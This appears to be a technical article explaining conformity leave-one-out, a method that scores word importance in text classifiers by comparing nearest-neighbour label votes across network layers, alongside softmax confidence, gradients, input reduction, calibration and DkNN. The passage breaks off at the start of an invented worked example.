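# Neighbor-Based Conformity Scores as Word Importance in Text Classifiers

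## Word importance by deletion and by gradient

Conformity leave-one-out explains a neural network's classification of a text by giving each word a score, where a higher score is meant to show that the word mattered more to the predicted label. To score a word, the method deletes it and finds the training examples that the network represents most similarly to the shortened text. If fewer of them carry the predicted label than before the deletion, the method counts the word as important. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) proposed it in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* to improve on an older and more common method, which also deletes words one at a time but measures the change in the probability that the network assigns to its original prediction.

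An attribution is a set of such numbers, one per word. People mostly want attributions so they can catch a network using words in ways that make no sense. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, then computed attributions for its predictions. The network had sensibly learned that "how many" calls for a number, but it had also learned, for no good reason, to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Nobody could have discovered that from an accuracy figure alone.

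### Two tasks

Most of the evidence about conformity comes from two tasks. The simpler one is sentiment classification, which means deciding whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. The usual test bed is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built from 11,855 movie-review sentences in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. For example, "Roger Dodger is one of the most compelling variations on this theme", a sentence about the film *Roger Dodger*, is labeled positive. Changing "most" to "least" flips the label. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The conformity experiments use the two-class version, which drops the neutral sentences and leaves 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

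Natural language inference is harder, because the input is a pair of sentences. Given a premise, the classifier has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus or SNLI. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The instructions gave this example for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field":

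| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

The label came first, and a worker then wrote a hypothesis to fit it. About 2,500 people wrote hypotheses, which average 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), against 14.1 for premises. Four more annotators judged a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five votes agreed in 98 percent of cases, so the labels are mostly sound. However, annotators can agree on a label even if the wording of the hypothesis gives it away. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used SNLI's development set to evaluate large language models.

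### From words to a probability

A neural classifier cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first looks up each word's vector, called its embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary word. Formally, the input word is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table selects the row that holds the word's embedding.

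The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns the vectors it receives into new ones. The vector that a layer computes for an input is called a hidden representation. Wallace and colleagues used two designs, a BiLSTM and a convolutional network. The BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions and updates a summary as it goes; the final summary represents the whole sentence. The convolutional network slides small filters over windows of three, four and five words and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. Both designs turn a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed length, which is needed later to measure the distance between two sentences. For SNLI, the same network encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, and two further layers process the two vectors, their product and their absolute difference.

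The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class c = exp(s_c) / Σ exp(s_j), with the sum running over all classes j.

With a score of 2 for positive and −1 for negative, the positive class gets a probability of about 0.95. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, y, and that probability is the model's confidence, f(y | x), where x is the input. The word "confidence" can suggest more, but here it means only this probability.

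Hidden representations also allow classification without a softmax. The k-nearest-neighbor vote runs every training example through the trained network and stores its hidden representation with its label. For a new input, it finds the k stored vectors closest to the input's own and predicts their most common label. If k is 5 and four of the neighbors are positive, the prediction is positive. The method also returns the neighbors themselves, which Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) count as a form of explanation in their review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, and the size of the majority, here four fifths. Conformity is a similar share, taken over several layers.

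### Deleting a word

Leave-one-out scores a word by taking it out and running the classifier again. In the standard version the score is the fall in confidence:

g(wᵢ | x, y) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the i-th word, x₋ᵢ is the input without it, and y is the label predicted for the full input, which stays fixed even if the shortened input would get a different label. The score is the confidence for the full input minus the confidence for the shortened one, so a word that raises confidence in y scores positive. In an invented example, if confidence in "positive" is 0.95 for the full *Roger Dodger* sentence and 0.70 without "compelling", then "compelling" scores +0.25. If confidence rises to 0.96 without "theme", "theme" scores −0.01.

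A score's sign shows whether the word supports or opposes the predicted class, not whether the word's sentiment is positive or negative. In a review that the network classifies as negative, "dull" should have a positive score because it supports the prediction.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) introduced the idea of erasing words. It scores a word by the relative change in the loss when the word is erased, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the *correct* label. A negative score means that erasing the word reduces the loss. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scores −0.82 because the network had treated the word as a sign of negative sentiment, and erasing it removes 82 percent of the loss. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which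 would make helpful words negative, but the tables and the discussion treat them as positive.) Unlike a difference of two probabilities, which always lies between −1 and 1, these scores have no upper limit. "Masterpiece" averages 104 in the BiLSTM, presumably because the loss was close to zero before the word was erased and the method divides by that loss.

Wallace and colleagues are only partly right when they remark in a footnote that the change in class score or in cross-entropy loss would be equivalent to the change in confidence. The loss for a fixed label falls whenever the label's probability rises, so ranking the words of a sentence by loss gives the same order as ranking them by confidence, though the gaps between words change. Ranking by the raw class score can give a different order, because the softmax also depends on the scores of the other classes. These discrepancies are small,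 but they show that there are several ways to measure how much the output changed, even before neighbors are considered.

Deleting a word can also leave an unnatural sentence. Without "compelling", the example reads "Roger Dodger is one of the most variations on this theme". Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about images with altered pixels, where the score may drop simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. A drop in confidence can therefore reflect both the loss of the word's meaning and the strangeness of the remaining text.

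### The gradient as a shortcut

Leave-one-out needs one extra run of the network for every word. The gradient gives an estimate of all the scores at once, and the derivation is short. Hold the rest of the sentence fixed and treat the confidence f as a function of one word's embedding, vᵢ. For a vector v′ near vᵢ, the first-order Taylor expansion replaces f by a straight-line approximation:

f(v′) ≈ f(vᵢ) + ∂f/∂vᵢ · (v′ − vᵢ)

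Now let the all-zero vector stand in for the missing word. Setting v′ = 0 and rearranging gives

f(vᵢ) − f(0) ≈ ∂f/∂vᵢ · vᵢ

The left side is the leave-one-out score, except that it blanks the word instead of deleting it. The right side is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, with the same sign convention. Wallace and colleagues get the same expression by differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector. Reducing the word's single 1 towards 0 shrinks the embedding in proportion, so the chain rule gives the same dot product. Sun and colleagues list the length of the gradient vector and the absolute value of the dot product as other forms of gradient saliency. Both discard the sign, so they do not distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it.

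For a sentence of n words, leave-one-out takes n forward passes plus one for the original sentence, or thirteen in all for the *Roger Dodger* sentence. The gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, regardless of sentence length. The difference is negligible for a single line from a movie review, but it can make leave-one-out impractical for long documents or for procedures that recompute the scores after every deletion.

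Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used the gradient estimate throughout and reported that it selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. Their procedure removes the *least* important word at each step, though, so this result is better evidence for the bottom of the ranking than for the top, which is where a reader of a highlighted sentence looks. There are also two theoretical reasons for caution. First, setting a word's embedding to zero is different from deleting the word, because a BiLSTM still takes a step when it meets a zero vector, and the words on either side do not become neighbors. Second, a Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps, and going from an embedding to zero may not be a small step.

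Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example where gradient times input fails. Let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The softmax function is similarly flat where the probability is close to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over many points on the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the actual input and the baseline. In the example this gives exactly 1, and in general the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. For text the baseline is the all-zero embedding, which they concede corresponds to no valid text. The average takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations,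 so for a short sentence the method takes more computation than plain deletion.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also averages, but over the maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added. For text, the noise would most naturally be added to the embeddings. The method averages because gradients can change sharply between inputs that look identical to a person and get the same label. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adopts the technique for the same reason.

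### From scores to a saliency map

A saliency map shows a sentence with each word shaded according to its score. Wallace and colleagues first divide each score by the total for the sentence, then color words that support the predicted class blue and words that oppose it red. (Sundararajan and colleagues use red for positive and blue for negative, so readers need the legend to interpret a map.) The division makes sentences comparable, but it hides how much the confidence changed. Suppose one sentence has two words whose deletion lowers the confidence by 0.30 and 0.10, another has two whose deletion lowers it by 0.003 and 0.001, and no other word has any effect. Both maps show shares of 0.75 and 0.25, although the words in the second sentence barely affect the confidence.

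So a map depends on several decisions as well as on the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method has to make assumptions about, among other things, what the absence of a feature means and what to compare the input with. The resulting explanations can differ substantially. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But their framework takes the output f as given, normally the score of the target class before the softmax, and deals with how to divide it among the features.

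Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also leave f unchanged, so Wallace and colleagues call such refinements orthogonal to their own, which keeps the crude deletion and replaces f. If confidence responds badly to missing words, distributing it more carefully among the words will not help much, so the first decision is which quantity to measure when a word is deleted.

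## Whether softmax confidence can measure a word's importance

Leave-one-out subtracts one confidence value from another, and the gradient approximates the same subtraction, so neither can be more reliable than the confidence values it uses. Wallace and colleagues argued that these values are poor because a network's confidence often stays high after the informative words are removed. If they are right, a small drop in confidence does not show that a word was unimportant, and a map built from such drops will misrepresent the words' importance.

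Overconfidence usually means that a network's confidence exceeds its accuracy on ordinary test inputs, so that fewer than 90 percent of the predictions made with 90 percent confidence are correct. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues that found this in neural networks of the time. But if confidence were too high by the same amount on every input, the excess would cancel in the subtraction. The argument depends instead on confidence staying high when the evidence disappears, and in 2018 the main support for that in text came from Feng and colleagues.

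### Input reduction

Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the word with the lowest importance, recomputes the scores, and repeats as long as the predicted label stays the same. To find the shortest remainder, they added a beam search that tries deleting up to five of the least important words at each step. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

For SNLI, Feng and colleagues shortened the hypothesis but not the premise. The classifier was BiMPM, a BiLSTM-based network that matches the two sentences. The shortened hypotheses averaged 1.50 words, compared with 2.27 for questions about a paragraph and 2.30 for questions about an image. Confidence was only slightly lower on the shortened inputs than on the originals for SNLI and the paragraph questions, and it was higher for the image questions.

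For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", the network predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. Input reduction cut the hypothesis to "dancing", and confidence in contradiction was still 0.706, even though "dancing" agrees with the premise and the conflict lies in "two man".

The unchanged label means little, since the procedure stops before the label changes. The important result is the confidence of 0.706. The procedure does not guarantee a value that high, because with three classes the model can predict a label with a probability just above one third.

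Feng and colleagues tested whether people could also classify the remnants. They took 200 correctly classified examples per task and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the remnants to another. The table shows the workers' accuracy on SNLI in percent. Its last column is for a retrained network, described below.

| Correct label | Original | Reduced | Reduced, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
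| Entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 32.37 |
| Neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.50 |
| Contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 63.90 |

On entailment, workers did worse than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They still did far better than guessing on contradiction, and their accuracy on neutral hardly changed. So it's an overstatement to call all the reduced hypotheses nonsensical. A single word can be good evidence of contradiction. For example, if the premise describes people running and the remaining word is "sleeping", a sensible person would choose contradiction too. However, workers showed no preference for the reduced hypotheses over ones shortened to the same length at random.

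These results also may not carry over to leave-one-out, which deletes one word, whereas input reduction deletes nearly all of them. Confidence could respond sensibly to one deletion even if it responds absurdly to seven. Feng and colleagues found it puzzling that leave-one-out picks words that look reasonable to people while input reduction leaves words that don't. Their more direct evidence is a single striking example of instability, in a question about which company won a free advertisement. When they deleted the least important word, "advertisement" went from most important to least important by leave-one-out.

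The argument also does little to explain Wallace and colleagues' main complaint about confidence maps, which is that they highlight too many unimportant words. If confidence barely reacts to missing evidence, the maps should instead miss important words. Wallace and colleagues suspected that confidence is oversensitive to irrelevant changes. A network could have both faults, but input reduction is evidence only for the lack of reaction.

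### Retraining the network to be less confident

Feng and colleagues tried to repair the network itself. They collected reduced versions of all the training examples and continued training with an objective that rewards two things: a high probability for the correct label on ordinary examples, and high entropy on the reduced ones. Entropy, written H, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and is highest when all classes are equally likely. Training maximizes

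Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

where x runs over ordinary examples, x̃ over reduced ones, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term (0.001 for SNLI).

Accuracy on SNLI was 85.71 percent before and 85.72 after, and the average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.50 to 2.20 words. The example above stopped at "two man dancing", which keeps the words that conflict with the premise. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs did not have this effect. Still, the improvement on SNLI was small. As the table shows, people's accuracy on reduced entailment examples rose only to 32.37 percent, about what guessing would give, and on neutral examples it fell slightly. The paragraph questions improved much more. Their reduced versions grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on them rose from 31.72 to 51.61.

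Retraining also produces a different network, which doesn't help explain the original one. Conformity leave-one-out keeps the trained weights and changes only how it scores the prediction.

### Whether the fault is the model's

If a network assigns high confidence to contradiction when its only input is "dancing", an attribution that gives the other words little importance describes the network correctly. The flaw is in the network, and hiding it would make the explanation worse.

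Feng and colleagues concede this for one of their own examples. A paragraph says where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" With "Broncos" deleted, nobody could know which team the question is about, but the network's confidence in where the answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92, and its confidence in where the answer ends fell only from 0.89 to 0.88. Leave-one-out would therefore not highlight "Broncos", and they count this as a failure of the model that leave-one-out correctly exposes. They add that leave-one-out won't reveal the problem when confidence goes wrong only after several deletions. That is true, but conformity leave-one-out has the same limit because it also deletes one word at a time.

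Work on images strengthens the objection. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used a procedure much like input reduction to keep only 5 percent of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. People correctly classified 19.2 percent of a sample of these reduced pictures, while networks trained on full pictures classified the reduced pictures about as accurately as full ones.

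They then trained new networks on the remnants alone. One design reached 92.49 percent accuracy on test remnants, against 92.52 percent for the same design trained and tested on full pictures. With a random 5 percent of the pixels, it reached only 50.25 percent. So the chosen pixels contain information about the label that people can't see, and poor calibration alone can't explain the high confidence. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of such a network should look like nonsense, and that methods biased towards what people find sensible may mislead them.

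Feng and colleagues did not run this experiment on text. In their closest test, they gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs, fifty per class, to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the original network 81.3 percent of the time. Two different networks are unlikely to agree so often unless both learned the pattern from the data.

The objection therefore defeats the simplest form of the argument, because a small change in confidence is a true fact about the network's output. It doesn't rule out using conformity to measure importance. Removing a word may change a hidden layer's representation even if it barely changes the final probability, and somebody might reasonably want to know that. But the attribution then explains something other than the probability, so it needs its own test of faithfulness.

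### Sentences unlike the training data

Confidence may also fall because the shortened sentence is unusual, rather than because the word is missing. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one particular trained network, there are no separate causes to distinguish, because removing the word changed the output.

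Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to reflect what the network learned from its training data. On an input unlike that data, the network's output also depends on accidents such as the random initial weights, because training had no chance to correct their influence there. They call the resulting attributions "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work, meaning that they convey something different from what people think they convey. This partly answers the objection that the model is at fault, since an attribution can describe a network correctly and still mislead its reader.

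To measure the problem, they trained two transformer language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on SNLI and on SST, with ten random seeds each. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random, in five different ways, and compared the loss of accuracy. Deleting tokens outright, as leave-one-out does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SST by up to 4.72 points more than hiding the same tokens from the network's attention mechanism. Setting embeddings to zero, the removal that the gradient formula approximates, lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the tokens with a special mask token. The measured effect of removing a word therefore depends on how it is removed as well as on which word it is. However, leave-one-out removes only one word from an SST sentence of about twenty, so its effect should be milder than these figures suggest.

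Hase and colleagues propose pairing every training example with a shortened copy that keeps its label but only 5 to 50 percent of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points.

This conflicts less than it first seems to with the approach of Feng and colleagues, who trained the network to be uncertain about shortened inputs. A remnant like "dancing" will appear with all three labels, so a network that has to predict the label from it does best by matching its probabilities to how often each label occurs. The results on SNLI support this reading. With ordinary BERT, a random search found small subsets of tokens on which confidence was on average 1.54 points higher than on the full input, much as in input reduction. After training on shortened inputs, confidence on the best subsets the search found was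 15.38 points lower than on the full input.

These problems also affect conformity, which depends on the same network's hidden representations of the same odd sentence. At best, conformity responds more sensibly to unfamiliar inputs, and whether it does depends on how the neighbors vote.

### Why temperature scaling does not fix the map

If confidence is too high, it seems natural to lower it. Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended, divides every class score by a number T before applying the softmax:

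probability of class c = exp(s_c / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing which class ranks first. T is chosen on a held-out set to make confidence match accuracy.

Wallace and colleagues argued that temperature scaling could not help, because it applies the same temperature T to every input and lowers the confidence of full and shortened sentences alike. They tested it and reported, without giving numbers, that the maps looked much the same as ordinary confidence maps. Calibrating the conformity score did not improve its maps either.

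In a task with two classes, such as SST, changing the temperature T cannot change how the words rank. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two class scores and rises with that gap at every T, so the word whose deletion shrinks the gap most always gets the highest score.

Temperature scaling does change the spacing between words' importance scores. Suppose a sentence has a logit gap of 6, and deleting one word reduces the gap to 1 while deleting another reduces it to 4. At T = 1, the confidence falls by 0.266 and 0.016 respectively, so the weaker word gets about 5.5 percent of the combined fall. At T = 3, the falls are 0.298 and 0.089, and its share is 23 percent. In this example, temperature scaling spreads the color over more words, which is the opposite of what Wallace and colleagues wanted. With three classes, as in SNLI, the order of the words can change too, because the confidence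 depends on the gaps to two rival classes.

Later research has been more favorable to calibration. *Calibrate to Interpret* (2022) found that it made saliency maps produced by masking parts of an image less patchy and improved their results in a deletion test. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, argue that calibration has to hold on the altered inputs as well as the intact ones. They prove that if the importance of a set of features is defined as how much seeing them reduces the network's loss, any calibration error on the altered inputs subtracts directly from that importance.

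A single temperature, fitted on intact inputs, often fails this requirement. With parts of the image blanked out, it reduced the largest calibration error of one image network from 0.418 to 0.181 but raised another's from 0.262 to 0.306. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, therefore groups inputs by the share removed and fits a separate temperature to each group, which reduced the second network's error to 0.008. ReCalX also improved the explanations. On a table of electricity data, retraining without the three features ranked highest raised the loss by 33 percent when the ranking used ReCalX and by 24 percent when it did not.

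They tested images and tables, and I would not expect the same gain for leave-one-out on text.

Leave-one-out removes exactly one word from each shortened version of a sentence, so ReCalX would give them all the same temperature. In a two-class task, the words' importance ranking would not change. ReCalX can help more with methods that compare inputs with very different amounts missing. Calibration error tends to grow with the share of an image removed, according to *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), and leave-one-out is at the low end of that range. The negative result of 2018 is therefore plausible for leave-one-out, but it does not show that calibration is useless for attributions in general.

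### Confidence in later classifiers

Models developed since 2018 differ considerably in how far their confidence can be trusted. According to the review of earlier work in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025), BERT and RoBERTa were less miscalibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had tested, while later models that generate text were often overconfident. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested language models that classify texts after seeing a few labeled examples in the prompt. Qwen-3.5-9B was reasonably well calibrated, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.3 percent for Phi-4-mini and 12.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Adding a small network to adjust the confidence reduced these gaps to 6.1 and 4.5 percent.

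Those figures are for intact inputs, but a word's importance depends on what the model does when evidence is missing. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) tested a language model on 400 questions after removing each question's supporting text. In 43.8 percent of cases the model's answers became varied, as they should. In 10.2 percent it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, and in 13.5 percent the same right answer, presumably from memory. So the failure that input reduction exposed still occurs, but in this test it occurred in only a small minority of cases.

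*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a text classifier on documents with all the evidence removed. Mean confidence was 0.57, and on a three-way sentiment question the classifier chose the same option for 90.7 percent of the documents. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) use the term "missingness bias" for this kind of drift towards one class. They reduce it with a linear correction of the class scores, fitted so that predictions on damaged inputs agree with those on intact ones. The correction worked better than temperature scaling, which cannot change the predicted class. They tested it on models including Llama-3.1-8B, which answered medical questions, but showed better explanations only for brain scans.

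A default class distorts leave-one-out importance scores. Suppose a sentiment classifier tends to predict "positive" when evidence is missing. Deleting the decisive word from a positive review then barely lowers the confidence, while deleting an equally decisive word from a negative review lowers it sharply, so the two words get very different scores.

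## From neighbor labels to a conformity score for each word

Conformity leave-one-out replaces the softmax probability with a vote among training examples. Wallace and colleagues based the vote on deep k-nearest neighbors (DkNN), which Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced for image classifiers in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. DkNN takes a nearest-neighbor vote at every layer of a trained network.

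### How DkNN classifies an input

DkNN stores every layer's representations of the training set. For a new input x, it finds the k nearest training examples separately at each of the l layers. The labels of the neighbors at layer λ make up a list Ω_λ. DkNN then counts, over all layers, the neighbors that do not carry a candidate label j. This count is the nonconformity of x with j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

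It is 0 if all neighbors at all layers have label j, and l × k if none of them do.

The count means little by itself, because three disagreeing neighbors out of 15 might be normal for a hard task and unusual for an easy one. DkNN therefore compares it with a calibration set, a few hundred labeled examples kept out of training. It computes the nonconformity of each calibration example with its correct label and collects the results in a set A. The p-value of label j is the share of these results that are at least as large as the new input's:

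p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

If p_j(x) is close to 0, almost no calibration examples fit their correct labels as badly as x fits label j. DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility of the prediction. It also reports 1 minus the second-largest p-value, which Papernot and McDaniel call confidence. Below, "confidence" always means softmax confidence, which is unrelated to this quantity.

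Suppose a sentiment network has three layers and k is 5, so there are 15 neighbors, of which 12 are positive. The nonconformity is 3 for "positive" and 12 for "negative". Suppose ten calibration examples have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Three of the ten are at least 3 and none is at least 12, so the p-values are 0.3 and 0. DkNN predicts "positive" with a credibility of only 0.3, even though four fifths of the neighbors are positive.

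P-values of this kind come from conformal prediction, a framework for producing sets of labels that contain the correct one with a chosen probability. Its usual formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator, as Vellore and Jha (2026) do in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, so that no p-value is exactly zero. DkNN does not add the 1s, which makes almost no difference with the 750 or 850 calibration images that Papernot and McDaniel used.

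Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, explain why the method uses neighbors from several layers. Their main case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. An altered image lies close to images of its true class in the early layers and moves towards the wrong class only in later ones. The neighbors' labels therefore conflict across layers and credibility falls, even when the softmax gives the wrong class a probability above 0.9.

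### From credibility to conformity

Wallace and colleagues drop the calibration set. Their conformity is the percentage of nearest neighbors that belong to the predicted class y. If all layers count equally, this is

c(x, y) = 1 − α(x, y) / (l × k)

Conformity leave-one-out then scores a word by the fall in c when the word is missing:

g(wᵢ | x, y) = c(x, y) − c(x₋ᵢ, y)

As in the confidence version, y stays fixed at the label predicted for the full input.

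Wallace and colleagues give no formula for combining the layers, so counting them all equally is an assumption. They say that a prediction gets high conformity only if it largely agrees with the training data at all layers. Taken literally, that fits the lowest of the layers' shares better than a pooled share, which can still be 0.8 when one layer out of five disagrees completely. Pooling is still the more likely reading, because they also say that the modified classifier outputs "probabilities based on conformity". Pooled shares add up to 1 over the classes, as probabilities should, whereas the lowest shares generally don't. Papernot and Frosst also describe DkNN's neighbors as a single pool of l × k examples.

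For a given label, conformity computed without a calibration set ranks inputs in the same order as credibility, apart from ties, because an input with more disagreeing neighbors can never have a higher p-value. For the same reason, the label with the most votes always has the largest p-value or ties for it.

However, calibration changes the spacing between scores. With the ten calibration examples above, losing one of 15 unanimous votes lowers conformity by 0.067 but credibility by 0.4, because four of the ten had no disagreeing neighbors. A calibrated map could therefore strongly color a word whose deletion changes a single vote. This may be why Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement when they calibrated conformity.

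The stored labels may also differ. Papernot and McDaniel store the labels from the dataset. Wallace and colleagues describe them as the model's own predictions, although their introduction mentions the labels of the training examples. The two versions differ only for training examples that the network misclassifies. If an annotator mislabeled a glowing review as negative but the network classifies it as positive, the review counts as a negative neighbor under the first version and a positive neighbor under the second.

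If the neighbors' labels are the network's predictions, conformity measures how consistently the network treats similar inputs. Wallace and colleagues give it a stronger meaning, which is how much the training data supports a decision. Vellore and Jha avoid choosing between predicted and true labels by keeping only the training examples that the network classifies correctly, for which the two are the same.

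### Exact search and the choice of distance

DkNN finds neighbors only approximately. The first layers of an image network can output tens of thousands of numbers, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together. The search checks only vectors that share a bucket with the input, so it can miss true neighbors.

Wallace and colleagues use a k-d tree instead, which repeatedly splits the stored vectors by one coordinate at a time and skips any branch too far away to contain a neighbor. The search is exact but slower, which they accepted in exchange for more accurate interpretations. Exactness matters more for leave-one-out than for classification because a word's score is the difference between two votes. If the search finds a neighbor for the full sentence but misses it for the shortened one, the removed word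 can seem more important than it is.

Fast searches can miss many neighbors. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested one on finding names in news text. Compressing the stored vectors reduced the running time from 4.99 to 3.32 seconds, but the search returned only 21 percent of the exact neighbors. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.96 points, presumably because the neighbors returned instead mostly had the same labels. Such substitutions might still change the score of a single word, which may depend on two or three votes, even when they have little effect on an average over thousands of predictions.

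Changing the search may also have changed which neighbors are closest. DkNN compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle θ between them, while k-d trees normally use straight-line distance. Wallace and colleagues do not say which distance they use. If the vectors are scaled to length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so both measures give the same neighbors. Without scaling, a long and a short vector that point the same way are close by cosine similarity but can be far apart by straight-line distance. Wallace and colleagues use the same number of neighbors as DkNN, k = 75 per layer, and report, without figures, that their results are robust to this choice.

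### The layers used for text

A nearest-neighbor search needs vectors of equal length, but leave-one-out changes the number of words. Wallace and colleagues therefore use the fixed-length summary from each recurrent or convolutional layer. The later layers are fully connected (each output depends on every input) and already have a fixed size. The table shows which layers contribute neighbors and how much one neighbor changes a pooled share.

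| Network | Layers that vote | Neighbors at k = 75 | Value of one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 3 recurrent, 2 fully connected | 375 | 0.0027 |
| Convolutional network | 1 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 300 | 0.0033 |
| SNLI classifier | 2 fully connected | 150 | 0.0067 |

For SNLI, both layers come after the network has combined the premise and the hypothesis. This makes sense because the label describes the pair, and a layer that has processed only the hypothesis has no premise to compare it with. But this choice leaves out the early layers, and much of the argument for DkNN depends on them.

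In a study of traffic sign photographs, Papernot and McDaniel found that neighbors have fewer different labels in later layers than in early ones. A classifier's last layers separate the classes, so neighbors there usually share the label the network is about to predict. If the same is true for SNLI, conformity on SNLI stays closer to the network's decision than the BiLSTM's conformity does on movie reviews, where three of the five votes come from earlier layers.

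### Accuracy of the neighbor vote

The neighbor vote's response to a missing word would be of little interest if the vote classified badly, so Wallace and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the softmax on six tasks. The tasks were SST, SNLI, customer reviews (CR), question type (TREC), opinion polarity (MPQA), and whether a sentence is subjective or objective (SUBJ). The figures are percentages.

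| Task | BiLSTM, softmax | BiLSTM, DkNN | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 86.7 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| CR | 82.7 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| TREC | 91.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| MPQA | 88.9 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| SUBJ | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| SNLI | 81.2 | 81.0 | – | – |

DkNN was slightly less accurate in eight of the eleven comparisons, but never by more than 0.4 points. On SST's 1,821 test sentences, a difference of 0.1 points is about two sentences. Papernot and McDaniel had found equally small differences on images: 99.2 against 99.1 percent on handwritten digits, 90.6 against 90.9 on house numbers, and 93.4 against 93.6 on traffic signs.

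The hidden representations therefore retain the information needed to classify whole inputs. But the softmax and the neighbor vote can have nearly equal accuracy and still make different predictions. On SST, the softmax misclassifies 13.3 percent of the test sentences and the vote 13.4 percent, so they would disagree on 26.7 percent if they never erred on the same sentence. The actual disagreement rate is surely much lower, since both use the same network, but the paper does not report it. That rate matters for deciding which of the two classifiers a conformity score explains. The comparison also covers only intact sentences, while half of every conformity score comes from a sentence with a word removed.

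### A worked example

In an invented example, a three-layer network classifies the sentence "the film is truly charming" as positive. With k = 5 neighbors per layer, the full sentence has 15 neighbors, all labeled positive. The table gives invented neighbor votes and drops in softmax confidence for each shortened sentence.

| Deleted word | Positive neighbors | Conformity | Fall in conformity | Fall in confidence |
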